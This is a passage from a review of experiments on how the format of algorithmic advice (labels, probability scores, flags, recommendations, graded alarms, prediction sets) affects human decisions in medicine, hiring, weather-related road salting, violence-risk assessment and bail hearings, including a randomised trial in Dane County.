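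The proposed remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The system would ask for the doctor's impression first and then show a score of 20%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The doctor would have to know that the score already includes that impression, to avoid counting it twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this with an online card game with 703 players, 302 of whom only supplied data for adjusting the AI. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, stated their confidence that a randomly drawn card would be red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's percentage and could revise both answers. Three groups had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards the players saw. In one group,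 the visible cards tended to overstate the pile's share of red when the true share was lower than the AI's percentage, and understate it when the true share was higher. Among rounds with the same AI percentage, these players therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely. The researchers call this a low degree of alignment.

When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the other two groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the low-alignment group. But these three groups differed in the evidence players held, not in the AI's output. A fourth group provides a cleaner test of changing the output. Its players saw cards chosen in the same way as in the low-alignment group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI to players' stated confidence. These players ended on the best guess about 2 percentage points more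 often than the low-alignment group. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was already the best one and weak when it wasn't.

The theory doesn't explain the 15-point gap well either. The researchers calculated the best accuracy that players could reach without treating a higher percentage as a reason for less confidence. It hardly differed between groups, so players must have fallen short of it for other reasons. Everyone in the game saw a percentage, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would have helped the low-alignment group.

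### Describing the case or recommending an action

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared a description of risk with a recommended action. The 438 clinicians and 516 other participants each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in mental health emergencies. For each call, they chose between medical help and the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly assigned each man's race and religion.

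One group got no AI advice. The other four saw output from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some of these participants read a recommendation to call for police help. Others read that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. The table gives the factor by which each kind of message multiplied the odds that a participant called the police, so 1 means no effect.

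| Participants and model | Recommended action | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Others, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Others, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. With biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high for African-American or Muslim men as for the comparison groups. Adam and colleagues found no such disparity with biased flags. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that the advantage of flags over recommendations is clear for Muslim men but could be due to chance for African-American men.

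The flags protected people from bad advice by making advice in general less influential. Even the unbiased model's flags had no detectable effect on the non-clinicians. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the model is right, and the experiment measured whom people called, not whether they chose correctly. The two versions also differed in content as well as wording. When the model detected no risk of violence, the recommending version displayed advice to send medical help, while the flagging version displayed nothing.

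A recommendation can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

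Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher criterion, c, means the person demands more evidence. Suppose half of all defendants would abscond. One judge detains 60% of those who would and 20% of those who wouldn't, and a second judge detains 80% and 40%. Both are right in 70% of cases and have a sensitivity of about 1.1, but c is 0.29 for the first judge and −0.29 for the second. If a needless detention counts as a loss of 1 and a missed bad outcome as a loss of 4, the expected loss per defendant is 0.9 for the first judge and 0.6 for the second.

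Benk and Miller asked 290 people in the UK whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant had no AI, a yes-or-no recommendation, a recommendation with explanations and uncertainty cues, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or the tools alone, a design Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven.

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with having no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with explanations and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and tools. It was 0.09 lower with the tools alone, which was not statistically significant. Each of these estimates had a standard error of 0.06, so the difference between a plain recommendation and the tools alone is also uncertain. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with the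 tools alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

A lower criterion isn't necessarily worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". They estimated a baseline criterion of 1.16, which is strict. If themes were present half the time and both errors were equally bad, the best criterion would be zero, and the recommendations would have moved people towards it. In a courtroom, the same shift could be harmful or useful depending on how bad each error is, so an experiment that reports only accuracy could miss the shift.

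### Recommendations designed for the person who receives them

McLaughlin and Spiess proposed choosing recommendations for their effect on the final decision, and tested the idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, and earned $2 if their decision on one randomly chosen applicant was correct. Whether an applicant was good or bad depended on their role and their personality type, which was one of five, A to E. Participants knew the role, and the algorithm had data on the type. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of those in communications. Someone who knew only the role, or only the type, could be right 76% of the time.

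Participants could consult a chart of the whole applicant pool and a description of their algorithm's rule.

| Rule | Recommendation | Correct decisions (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | None | 69.5% (0.7) |
| Predictive | Hire, except type A | 76.2% (0.5) |
| Triage | As predictive, but silent on B and C | 78.8% (0.8) |
| Complementary | Hire, except types A and E | 81.6% (0.7) |
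| Complementary triage | As complementary, but silent on B and C | 80.1% (1.1) |

The predictive rule is the best one for an algorithm that decides alone. It recommends hiring type E applicants because most of them are good. But that majority depends on the engineers among them, whom participants would hire anyway. Most type E applicants for other roles are bad, and those are the cases where participants need help, so the complementary rule advises against hiring type E. It would make more mistakes than the predictive rule if a company applied it automatically, but it raised participants' accuracy by 5.4 points. Participants mostly overrode it when the applicant was an engineer, as the design assumed.

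Withholding advice on types B and C raised accuracy by 2.6 points with the predictive rule. With the complementary rule, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, which could be chance. That second combination, called complementary triage, should in theory have been the best rule. A perfect reasoner using it would make only one mistake in 25 decisions, but participants made about five. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the rule was too complicated. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 gave at least one wrong answer to questions about how their algorithm worked.

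This supports the theory that a neutral message can help, but it also suggests that much of the benefit disappears if the other recommendations already suit the user. The experiment doesn't test the theory's explanation, that people fear overruling advice, because participants faced no penalty for overruling the algorithm. Participants also didn't see a score or the applicant's type. Anyone who knew the type could in principle have been right every time, so the game can't show whether well-chosen recommendations work better than full disclosure.

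The game's designers also knew what participants knew and which applicants participants would hire without advice. They could not have advised against type E without this knowledge, which designers would rarely have outside the game. A company would have to estimate it from its managers' past decisions, and it couldn't tell from those decisions when managers would follow advice.

### Prediction sets

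A prediction set is a list of the outcomes that an algorithm can't rule out at a chosen error rate. A 90% prediction set contains the true outcome in 90% of cases. Prediction sets can be useful when there are many possible outcomes, because one might cut twenty possible diagnoses to three.

If the only outcomes are that a defendant returns to court or doesn't, the prediction set can contain the first, the second or both, meaning "yes", "no" or "don't know". When the permitted error rate is high, the set can also be empty, but only for scores near 50%, so an empty set also means "don't know". The prediction set is therefore a three-category output with two cutoffs on the risk score.

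If calibrated scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a 90% prediction set would give "will return" for risks below about 32%, "won't return" for risks above about 68%, and "don't know" in between. The man with a 35% risk would get "don't know", as would 37% of all defendants. "Don't know" covers both outcomes, so it can't be wrong. All the errors are therefore among the definite answers, about 16% of which are wrong. A judge who read "90%" as the reliability of a definite answer would trust it too much. If the designer lowered the guarantee to 75%, the two cutoffs would meet at 50% and the set would become an ordinary label.

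These cutoffs depend on the error rate, not on the costs of the two errors. If a judge's threshold for detention is a 10% risk, "will return" covers both defendants with a 5% risk, whom the judge should release, and defendants with a 30% risk, whom the judge should detain. To make "don't know" useful, a designer would have to set the cutoffs according to those costs and what the judge can add, as in the theory of neutral messages.

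### What people learn from a label or a score

A display may also affect how people judge later cases without the AI. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each, then judged 100 and saw the AI's output after each. Finally, they took a test with neither.

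The AI was right about 94% of the time. A third of the participants saw only its classification, "blast" or "non-blast". Another third saw well-calibrated probabilities. The rest saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated how likely it was to be right.

Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. In the group that saw them, the average squared gap between participants' stated probabilities and how often cells were blasts fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while it hardly changed in the other groups. Accuracy rose from roughly 70% by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups. Participants who saw the cautious probabilities had learned to be less certain in general, but apparently not which cells to be less sure about.

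People may have learned no more from the calibrated probabilities than from the classification because the two looked so similar. More than 80% of the probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The choice between a label and a score therefore affects fewer cases as an algorithm becomes more accurate, provided the cutoff suits the decision.

The result does not justify showing doctors distorted scores while they decide. A doctor with a 6% threshold who trusted an overcautious score would operate on patients whose real risk was below 6%. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* itself recommends keeping the accurate probability available and disclosing any change made for teaching.

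### Small stakes, short sessions and bundled changes

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. A wrong answer in the census task cost 2 cents, and nobody's career depended on a hiring decision. The clinicians in the crisis-line experiment followed recommendations even though no patient could be harmed and no one would review their choices. In a real emergency room, they might follow advice more closely for fear of blame, or check it more carefully out of concern for the patient.

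The sessions were also short, ranging from 8 decisions in the crisis-line experiment to 160 judgements with a label in the age experiment. A judge who sees the same label for years might learn how often people just above the cutoff come back to court, or might stop reading the rest of the file. Benk and Miller found that people's criterion fell further between the first ten decisions and the last ten when they had a recommendation, with or without explanations. Their experiment therefore probably ended before people had settled into a habit.

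The experiments also gave different feedback. Participants in the census task learned the right answer after every case, but those in the hiring game never did. The hiring participants knew the whole applicant pool, which they could use to judge the advice. Most users of a risk score don't have that kind of information. Differences in the two experiments' results could therefore come from what people knew about the algorithm's mistakes as easily as from the form of its advice.

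## Earlier tests with alarms, weather warnings and violence-risk reports

Engineers, meteorologists and psychiatrists were choosing between labels and scores long before current AI. They studied whether people still act on a system's warnings after it has been wrong many times, a question that recent AI experiments mostly leave out.

### Alarms that grade their warnings

Most alarms are yes-or-no labels. A monitor in a cockpit, a chemical plant or an intensive care unit takes a continuous reading and sounds when the reading passes a cutoff. Designers usually set the cutoff low so that the monitor misses few real problems, but it then often sounds when nothing is wrong. After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

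The sensitivity measure d′ shows how well a monitor separates faults from normal readings. A person deciding whether to act on an alarm needs the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be real. This share falls when faults are rarer or the cutoff is lower, even if d′ stays the same.

One remedy is a likelihood alarm, which has more than two levels, each corresponding to a different chance that something is wrong. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested one on people doing a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a screen came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. They concluded that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. But only four people took part, and the likelihood alarm worked better than a two-level alarm only when the workload was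 high.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, ran a larger test with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, which meant subtracting one three-digit number from another, while about six containers a minute passed a checking station. Thirty percent of the containers were faulty. Participants could repair a container or let it pass, and knew nothing about it except the alarm's colour. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each needless repair or missed fault.

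| Alarm | Colour | Times shown per 100 containers | Share really faulty | Containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

All three alarms had the same d′ and showed green for the same number of containers. Participants made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The response counts imply about 35 wrong decisions for the 68 alerts with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly.

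Participants in the two-level group responded to plain alarms too often given the scoring, although Wiczorek and colleagues describe the 30 ignored alarms as a cry-wolf effect. Both kinds of error were penalized equally, so responding made sense only if a fault was more than 50% likely, and a plain red light meant only a 43% chance. Someone who ignored every alarm would have made about 29 mistakes instead of 35. The alarm's cutoff was too low for these penalties, so the label was of no use to a careful user.

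Participants seem to have done something closer to probability matching, which means responding to alarms about as often as they are real. This is a poor strategy because, if 75% of alarms are real, someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time, while someone who always responds is right 75% of the time.

### More levels or a better cutoff

People with the four-level alarm repaired every red container, most amber ones and almost no yellow ones. They were using it much like a two-level alarm with a cutoff between yellow and amber. *Do we really need more stages?* (2020) reports a later experiment in the same simulated plant, which tested this explanation by giving one group that two-level alarm. The results cover 59 participants.

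People who used the two-level alarm with the higher cutoff achieved a higher d′ than those with the low-cutoff, three-level or four-level alarm. They also missed the fewest faults, even though their alarm itself missed about seven of the thirty, while each of the others missed about one. About 69% of the high-cutoff alarm's alerts were real, and everyone in effect obeyed it, while people with the other alarms ignored many real alerts.

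A perfect reasoner would have made about 18 mistakes per 100 containers with the plain higher-cutoff alarm, the three-level alarm or the four-level alarm. The extra levels would not have reduced mistakes because participants had no private information, the two kinds of error carried equal penalties, and the higher cutoff was already close to the decision threshold. The same reasoner would have ignored the plain low-cutoff alarm and made 30 mistakes per 100.

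Treating the two errors as equally bad is unrealistic for a dangerous plant. If a missed fault were nine times as bad as a needless repair, obeying the higher-cutoff alarm would give a loss of 74 per 100 containers (11 needless repairs and 7 missed faults), compared with 48 for the low-cutoff alarm. Which alarm is safer would then depend on how many people kept obeying the low-cutoff one, which is wrong more than half the time. *Do we really need more stages?* recommends a four-level alarm as a compromise for designers who can't accept an alarm that misses more faults.

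An earlier experiment in the same plant, which Wiczorek and colleagues summarise, compared a plain alarm with a three-level one. Without a way to check, people repaired 70% of the containers that set off the plain alarm. With the three-level alarm, they repaired 99% of red containers and 31% of yellow ones, and made fewer mistakes. Other participants could check before acting, as people can in many jobs, by opening a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Those with the plain alarm opened it for 92% of alerts, while those with the three-level alarm opened it for 92% of yellow warnings but only 37% of red alarms.

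Once people could check the containers, the two groups made about equally few mistakes about them, but the group with the graded alarm completed more chemical orders. This suggests that grading might save time for a doctor or judge who has a file to read, by showing which cases need a careful look, even if it doesn't improve their decisions. The two later experiments found no improvement in the ordering task, but people couldn't check the containers in either one.

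### When people underuse a good aid

Graded advice has helped people less when the aid was very accurate. In Bartlett and McCarley (2017), *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Australian participants looked at images made of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. An automated aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. One group of 36 saw the answer with a number for the strength of the evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", while another group of 36 saw only the colour.

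The aid raised people's sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 when they saw the number and by 0.55 when they saw only the label. The difference of 0.07 in favour of the label had a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.41. In a third group, which saw the number and earned points for correct answers, the gain was 0.58. Accuracy in all three groups rose from about 84% to about 90%, but participants would have been right more often if they had always copied the aid.

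Even perfect use of the number could have added little. If a person and an aid make independent errors, the best way of combining their graded evidence gives

d′ together = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²)

The participants had a d′ of about 2 and the aid had a d′ of 3. Combining their evidence optimally would give a d′ of 3.6, or about 96% correct. A person who saw only the aid's colour could get up to about 95% correct by requiring strong evidence to disagree with the aid and only weak evidence to agree. Replacing the label with a score could therefore have added only one or two percentage points, while people's underuse of the aid lowered their accuracy by at least five.

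The number was also hard to interpret. If the two colours were equally common, "Orange 2.14" meant a 99.8% chance that the aid was right, while "Orange 0.30" would have meant about 71%. Participants knew only that higher numbers were more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley therefore tried other formats in the same task in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019): likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, and expressions of confidence in words, with or without a visual display. People performed about equally well with all of them, and well below the best possible level, so clearer wording didn't help. Every format combined a label with some measure of strength, so these experiments don't compare the score with a plain label.

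The underuse may get worse as aids improve. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 participants on a detection task, varying the task's difficulty and the reliability of an aid. Participants consistently performed below the best possible level with the aid, and they used it less efficiently as it became more useful.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) found that graded alarms could even do harm. Graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other banned items, which were in 30% of the bags. Each student screened 100 images with a plain alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and another 100 with a graded alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The alarm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the student's group.

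The plain and graded alarms did not differ significantly at 70% and 80% reliability. At 90%, people had a d′ of about 2.8 with the plain alarm and 1.87 with the graded one, compared with 2.56 for the machine alone. The graded alarm gave people at least as much information, but Zhou suggests that its extra messages caused confusion and stress and gave people more chances to make errors.

This is weak evidence because each reliability group had only six people. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the machine, even though the 90% group did worse than the machine on average with the graded alarm. Still, the result fits a wider pattern. Grading helped most in the chemical plant, where the plain alarm was wrong more often than right. When "Danger" is right about 80% of the time, as it was in Zhou's 90% group, most people can just follow it.

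Bartlett and McCarley cite six earlier studies in which people did better with graded alarms and two that found no such benefit. In one of the two, Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a three-level warning of possible collisions between aircraft was no better than a two-level one. Its levels were based on the distance between aircraft, which indicates urgency more than likelihood. The other, the 44-student plant experiment, found fewer errors with graded alarms but no fewer missed faults.

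### Weather forecasts with and without probabilities

Murphy's cost-loss analysis showed that calibrated probabilities are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts to people who use them well. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, describe "much debate" among researchers and forecasters about whether ordinary people use probabilities well.

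In *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006), participants in an economics laboratory used temperature forecasts to decide whether to pay for salting a road before a possible frost. Those who also saw each forecast's margin of error made better decisions than those who saw only the predicted temperature.

In three experiments published in 2012, Joslyn and LeClerc added advice to the comparison. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. All of them saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Some also saw a numerical estimate of its uncertainty, some saw advice on whether to salt, and some saw both. The advice was similar to an official weather warning.

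People who saw a numerical uncertainty estimate salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't have. They also trusted the forecast more. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty estimate gave the best results. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people became reluctant to pay for salt, but less so if they saw the uncertainty estimate.

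Advice alone probably failed because good advice about rare, costly events often looks wrong. These managers had no private information about the weather, and the advice already took the costs into account, so in theory a label with its cutoff at the decision threshold should have been as good as a probability, as it was in the chemical plant.

If salting costs $1,000 and an icy road costs $6,000, the decision threshold is about a 17% chance of frost. On nights with a 20% chance, the manager should salt, because not salting costs $1,200 on average, but four out of five of those nights will have no frost. A manager who sees only "salt the roads" may conclude after a week that the adviser is bad at forecasting, while one who also sees "20% chance of frost" has no reason to be surprised. In the plant, by contrast, the threshold was 50%, and people who followed the higher-cutoff alarm usually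 saw that it was right.

LeClerc and Joslyn later tested the effect of false alarms directly, in a 2015 paper on the cry-wolf effect, by varying how often the advice to salt proved unnecessary. People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice or how well they decided, but adding a probability improved both. A forecaster worried about losing the public's trust might therefore gain more from publishing the probability than from moving the cutoff slightly.

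Average results could hide people who can't use percentages. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) examined cognitive and demographic differences between users. In the version published in 2018, Grounds and Joslyn reported that probabilities improved decisions for everyone except people with extremely low numeracy, and made them worse for no group. More numerate people also made better decisions with every format, so some of their advantage came from handling the costs well rather than from reading the forecast.

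These results come closer to supporting a score than the alarm experiments did, but they also show that advice is useful. A person who knows only the chance of frost still has to work out the threshold for acting. The advice already includes that calculation, and the probability gives the person a reason to follow it even after several false alarms. The experiments used imaginary roads and a fixed penalty for each error, so the advice always suited the person who received it.

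### What "high risk" means in a violence report

Psychiatrists and psychologists assess whether patients or prisoners are likely to be violent, and the results can affect whether someone leaves hospital or prison. Some tools add up points from a fixed list of risk factors. Others use structured professional judgement, in which a clinician considers a fixed list of factors and then chooses a category such as low, moderate or high.

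Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014), in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, collected results for eight widely used tools. Their review covered 13,045 people in 57 samples from 13 countries. To compare studies of different lengths, they divided the share of high-risk people who became violent by the number of years of follow-up.

| Tool | Who or what it assesses | Lowest yearly rate in a "high risk" group | Highest | Mean |
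|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99 | Sexual offenders | 3.4% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| VRAG | Adult offenders' violence risk | 6.5% | 75.0% | 22.4% |
| SAVRY | Violence risk in young people | 4.3% | 100% | 38.6% |
| HCR-20 | Adults' violence risk, by professional judgement | 5.0% | 100% | 40.6% |

Across all the tools, the median rate was 12.9% a year, and half of the samples fell between 6.5% and 19%. Singh and colleagues estimate that 92% of the variation between samples reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

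The highest figures exaggerate the spread because some follow-up periods lasted only about a month. If 10% of the people in a hospital ward became violent within a month, dividing by a twelfth of a year would give an annual rate of 120%, which the researchers would have capped at 100%. The tools also assess different groups and kinds of violence, so differences between tools are less informative than differences within a single tool. Even for Static-99, which has the narrowest range in the table, the highest rate is four times the lowest.

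Much of the variation comes from how common violence is where people use the tool. Suppose a tool labels 70% of the people who will be violent "high risk", along with 30% of those who won't, wherever it is used. In a clinic where 10% of patients become violent, 21% of the "high risk" group will do so. In a clinic where 40% become violent, the figure is 61%. Singh and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The odds of violence in the high-risk group were 7% higher for each additional percentage point of violence among people outside it, so a ten-point rise would roughly double the odds.

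The position of the cutoff also matters. People rated high risk by a points-based tool had 25% lower odds of violence than those rated high risk by clinicians using structured judgement. Singh and colleagues doubt that the clinicians were better at spotting danger, because both kinds of tool rank people about equally well. More probably, the points-based tools had a lower cutoff for "high risk". High-risk groups also had higher rates of violence in studies with fewer men, which suggests that the tools gave too much weight to being male.

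In a questionnaire experiment, 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what verbal risk terms meant, and their estimates for one group of violent offenders changed when they compared it with another group. A clinician who has just assessed a very dangerous man may therefore read "moderate risk" on the next report as a lower probability than a colleague would.

The vagueness is a particular problem when the law sets a threshold. Washington State, for example, allows courts to confine some sexual offenders after their sentences if they are more likely than not to reoffend. Its courts have interpreted this as a probability above 50%. A court can't tell from the label "high risk" whether someone meets this test, because the same label has been applied to groups with reoffending rates both above and below 50%.

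But replacing the label with a published percentage would not solve the problem, because a manual's figure of 60% may not be calibrated for another hospital. Singh and colleagues object to assigning fixed probabilities without knowing local rates, and they note that clinicians had no systematic source for those rates.

### What professionals prefer and what helps them

*The case against categorical risk estimates* (2018) reports that judges and practitioners prefer categories to numbers, even though they disagree about how much risk "high" means. The paper argues against categories but notes that the Static-99 and HCR-20 require evaluators to use them. Many clinicians therefore have little choice, and some of the preference may come from familiarity.

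Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of research on how jurors see a defendant's risk of violence, reports that many evaluators also avoid numbers because they doubt that research supports specific figures and fear that apparent precision will mislead judges and juries. The variation between samples is a good reason for the first concern. But a category made from an unreliable score is no more reliable than the score, and it makes the problem harder to notice. A lawyer given only "high risk" has much less to question than one given "60%", who can ask where the figure came from and whether it applies locally.

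There is less evidence on whether numbers lead to better decisions. In another experiment, 60 experienced forensic clinicians read case histories of one higher-risk and one lower-risk man and made hypothetical decisions about them. Decisions counted as good if they placed the higher-risk man under closer supervision. A summary statement of the likelihood of violence improved communication of the risk. In the questionnaire experiment, adding words such as "high risk" to a numerical probability had no effect on clinicians' hypothetical decisions.

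These experiments support giving clinicians an explicit estimate of likelihood, but supervising the higher-risk man more closely is better only if the threshold for closer supervision lies between the two men's risks. Ranking two cases correctly is easier than deciding how much supervision each needs, and a label can also rank cases.

Preferences have been a poor guide in the other fields too. Loan specialists often chose a different format from the one they had made their best decisions with. In Zhou's X-ray experiment, people working with the 70% reliable system said in interviews that they wanted more information even if it slowed them down, but their detection was not significantly better with the graded alarm. Preferences may still matter, because a report that contains only percentages won't help judges who refuse to read them.

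*Fairness, objectivity, and probability* also lists formats that compare people with one another, such as percentile ranks. Palo Alto University describes these as ways to communicate numerical results, but a percentile is not a probability. A man who scores higher than 90% of other prisoners could have a 10% chance of violence in one prison and a 50% chance in another. The violence tools rank people moderately well. When one person who became violent and one who didn't are chosen at random, the violent person has the higher score about 70% of the time. A hospital could use that ranking to fill ten supervised places, but a court could not use it to decide whether someone's risk exceeds a fixed legal threshold.

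### What carries over to present algorithms

False alarms are also a problem outside the laboratory, and the problem may be much worse there because faults were unusually common in the simulated plant. If 3% of containers were faulty instead of 30%, only about 5% of the plain alarm's alerts would be real. Even the red level of the graded alarms, which was right 88% of the time in the experiment, would be right only about 34% of the time. A hospital or court that copied the colours without recalculating these figures would be asking people to trust a "high" level that is usually wrong.

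The success of the higher-cutoff alarm is harder to transfer to judges and doctors. People in that experiment knew nothing about a container except its colour, so obeying the alarm was the best they could do. A judge or doctor usually has information that the algorithm lacks, and would waste it by always obeying. The experiment in which people could inspect containers is a closer match, but the picture they inspected always gave the right answer, which a defendant's file does not.

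A hospital or court with electronic records can also compare its algorithm's scores with local outcomes and recalibrate them, which users of the older violence tools could not do. It could then show a percentage that has matched local outcomes, or print the share of local "high risk" cases that ended badly beside that label.

People in these experiments also learned about mistakes that many users of algorithms can't detect. A road manager finds out every morning whether the road froze, even if it was salted. But a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. The judge therefore can't identify false alarms and may keep trusting a poor "high risk" label, while a road manager would stop trusting an equally poor frost warning within weeks.

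## Randomised trials in courts and child protection

Randomised trials can show what algorithmic advice does in courts and public agencies, where officials often can't see their own mistakes. In each new case, chance determines whether the official sees the algorithm's output. Cases with and without the output are then alike on average, so a clear difference in decisions or later events must come from supplying it.

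Randomised trials in courts and child protection usually compare decisions made with algorithmic advice to decisions made without it. They rarely include a group that sees the same prediction in another format, so they can show that a score helped but not whether a label would have helped more. Trials in a Wisconsin bail court and a Colorado child protection agency gave different results, but format is only one of many possible reasons.

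### Bail hearings in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. In cases selected by something like a coin flip, the judge at the first hearing received a paper printout with the assessment's scores and violence flag, plus the county formula's recommendation. In the other cases, the judge had only the usual information (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

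Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout, choosing between cash bail (the cautious action) and release on a signature.

| | Cash bail set when the formula advised release | Cash bail set when the formula advised cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without printout | 89 of 599 (15%) | 149 of 344 (43%) |
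| With printout | 70 of 613 (11%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

The printout raised the judge's agreement with the formula by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Total use of cash bail stayed at about 25%, because the judge imposed it more often when the formula advised it and less often when it did not. The judge remained more lenient than the formula, which advised cash bail in about 36% of cases.

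### Comparing decisions when outcomes are missing

The county's records show which releases were mistakes, but not which people given cash bail would have caused no trouble if released on a signed promise to return to court. People who stayed in jail could not miss court, and those who paid may have appeared only to recover their money.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Both should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature, whatever that share is. If the printout leads the judge to release more of them, it must lead the judge to set cash bail for equally many fewer:

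change in needless bail = −(change in releases that end well)

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the printout, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 560 behave and 190 are arrested. With it, the judge also releases 750, of whom 575 behave and 175 are arrested. The judge therefore makes 15 fewer mistaken releases with the printout and, by the formula, 15 fewer needless bail decisions, so the error rate is 3 points lower. The method gives this difference without requiring data on how many of the 250 people given bail in each group would have behaved, but it does not give the two error rates themselves.

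The analysis assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision. This may not be exactly true, because the county's formula also recommended a level of supervision, which the analysis leaves out. If the printout led the judge to order more check-ins, some defendants may have behaved better for that reason.

The printout did not significantly change the error rate, whether the bad outcome was a missed court date, any new arrest or a new violent arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval for new arrests that extends about 7 percentage points either way.

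The printout was unlikely to improve accuracy enough for the trial to detect, because it changed so few decisions. If it moved 5.6% of them towards the recommendation and 70% of those changes were right, accuracy would rise by 5.6 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about 2.2 percentage points. The trial shows that the printout didn't greatly change the judge's decisions, but it can't rule out an improvement as large as the one loan specialists got from a label.

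Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where the judge should see the advice. The best rule they found shows the judge the advice only for defendants who have fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests, and a violence flag. This rule would cut the error rate by about 1 point compared with never giving advice. The evidence for withholding advice selectively is weak, because they chose the rule using the same data they used to estimate its benefit.

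### Replacing the judge with the formula

The formula alone never decided bail in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate its recommendation for every defendant. The outcome is known for anyone the judge released, even if the formula advised bail, but nobody knows what would have happened on release when the judge set bail and the formula advised release. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the highest and lowest error rates the formula could have had relative to the judge.

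The formula would have set needless cash bail more often. Whether it would have done worse overall depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests, the data clearly favour the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release, which corresponds to a decision threshold of 64%. The threshold is 62% for missed court dates and 26% for arrests for violent crime. Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive, though the data did not favour the formula at any threshold tested.

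The result for violence was almost inevitable because only about 5% of cases led to a new violent arrest. A formula that advises bail in 36% of cases must be needlessly cautious in most of them if preventing violence is the only goal, but the county didn't design it for that goal alone.

Decisions by Llama 3, a language model from 2024, were also harsher than the judge's when it was given the same facts the assessment uses. Neither comparison tests a score against a label, because both turn the algorithm's output directly into an action.

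### What happened after the hearings

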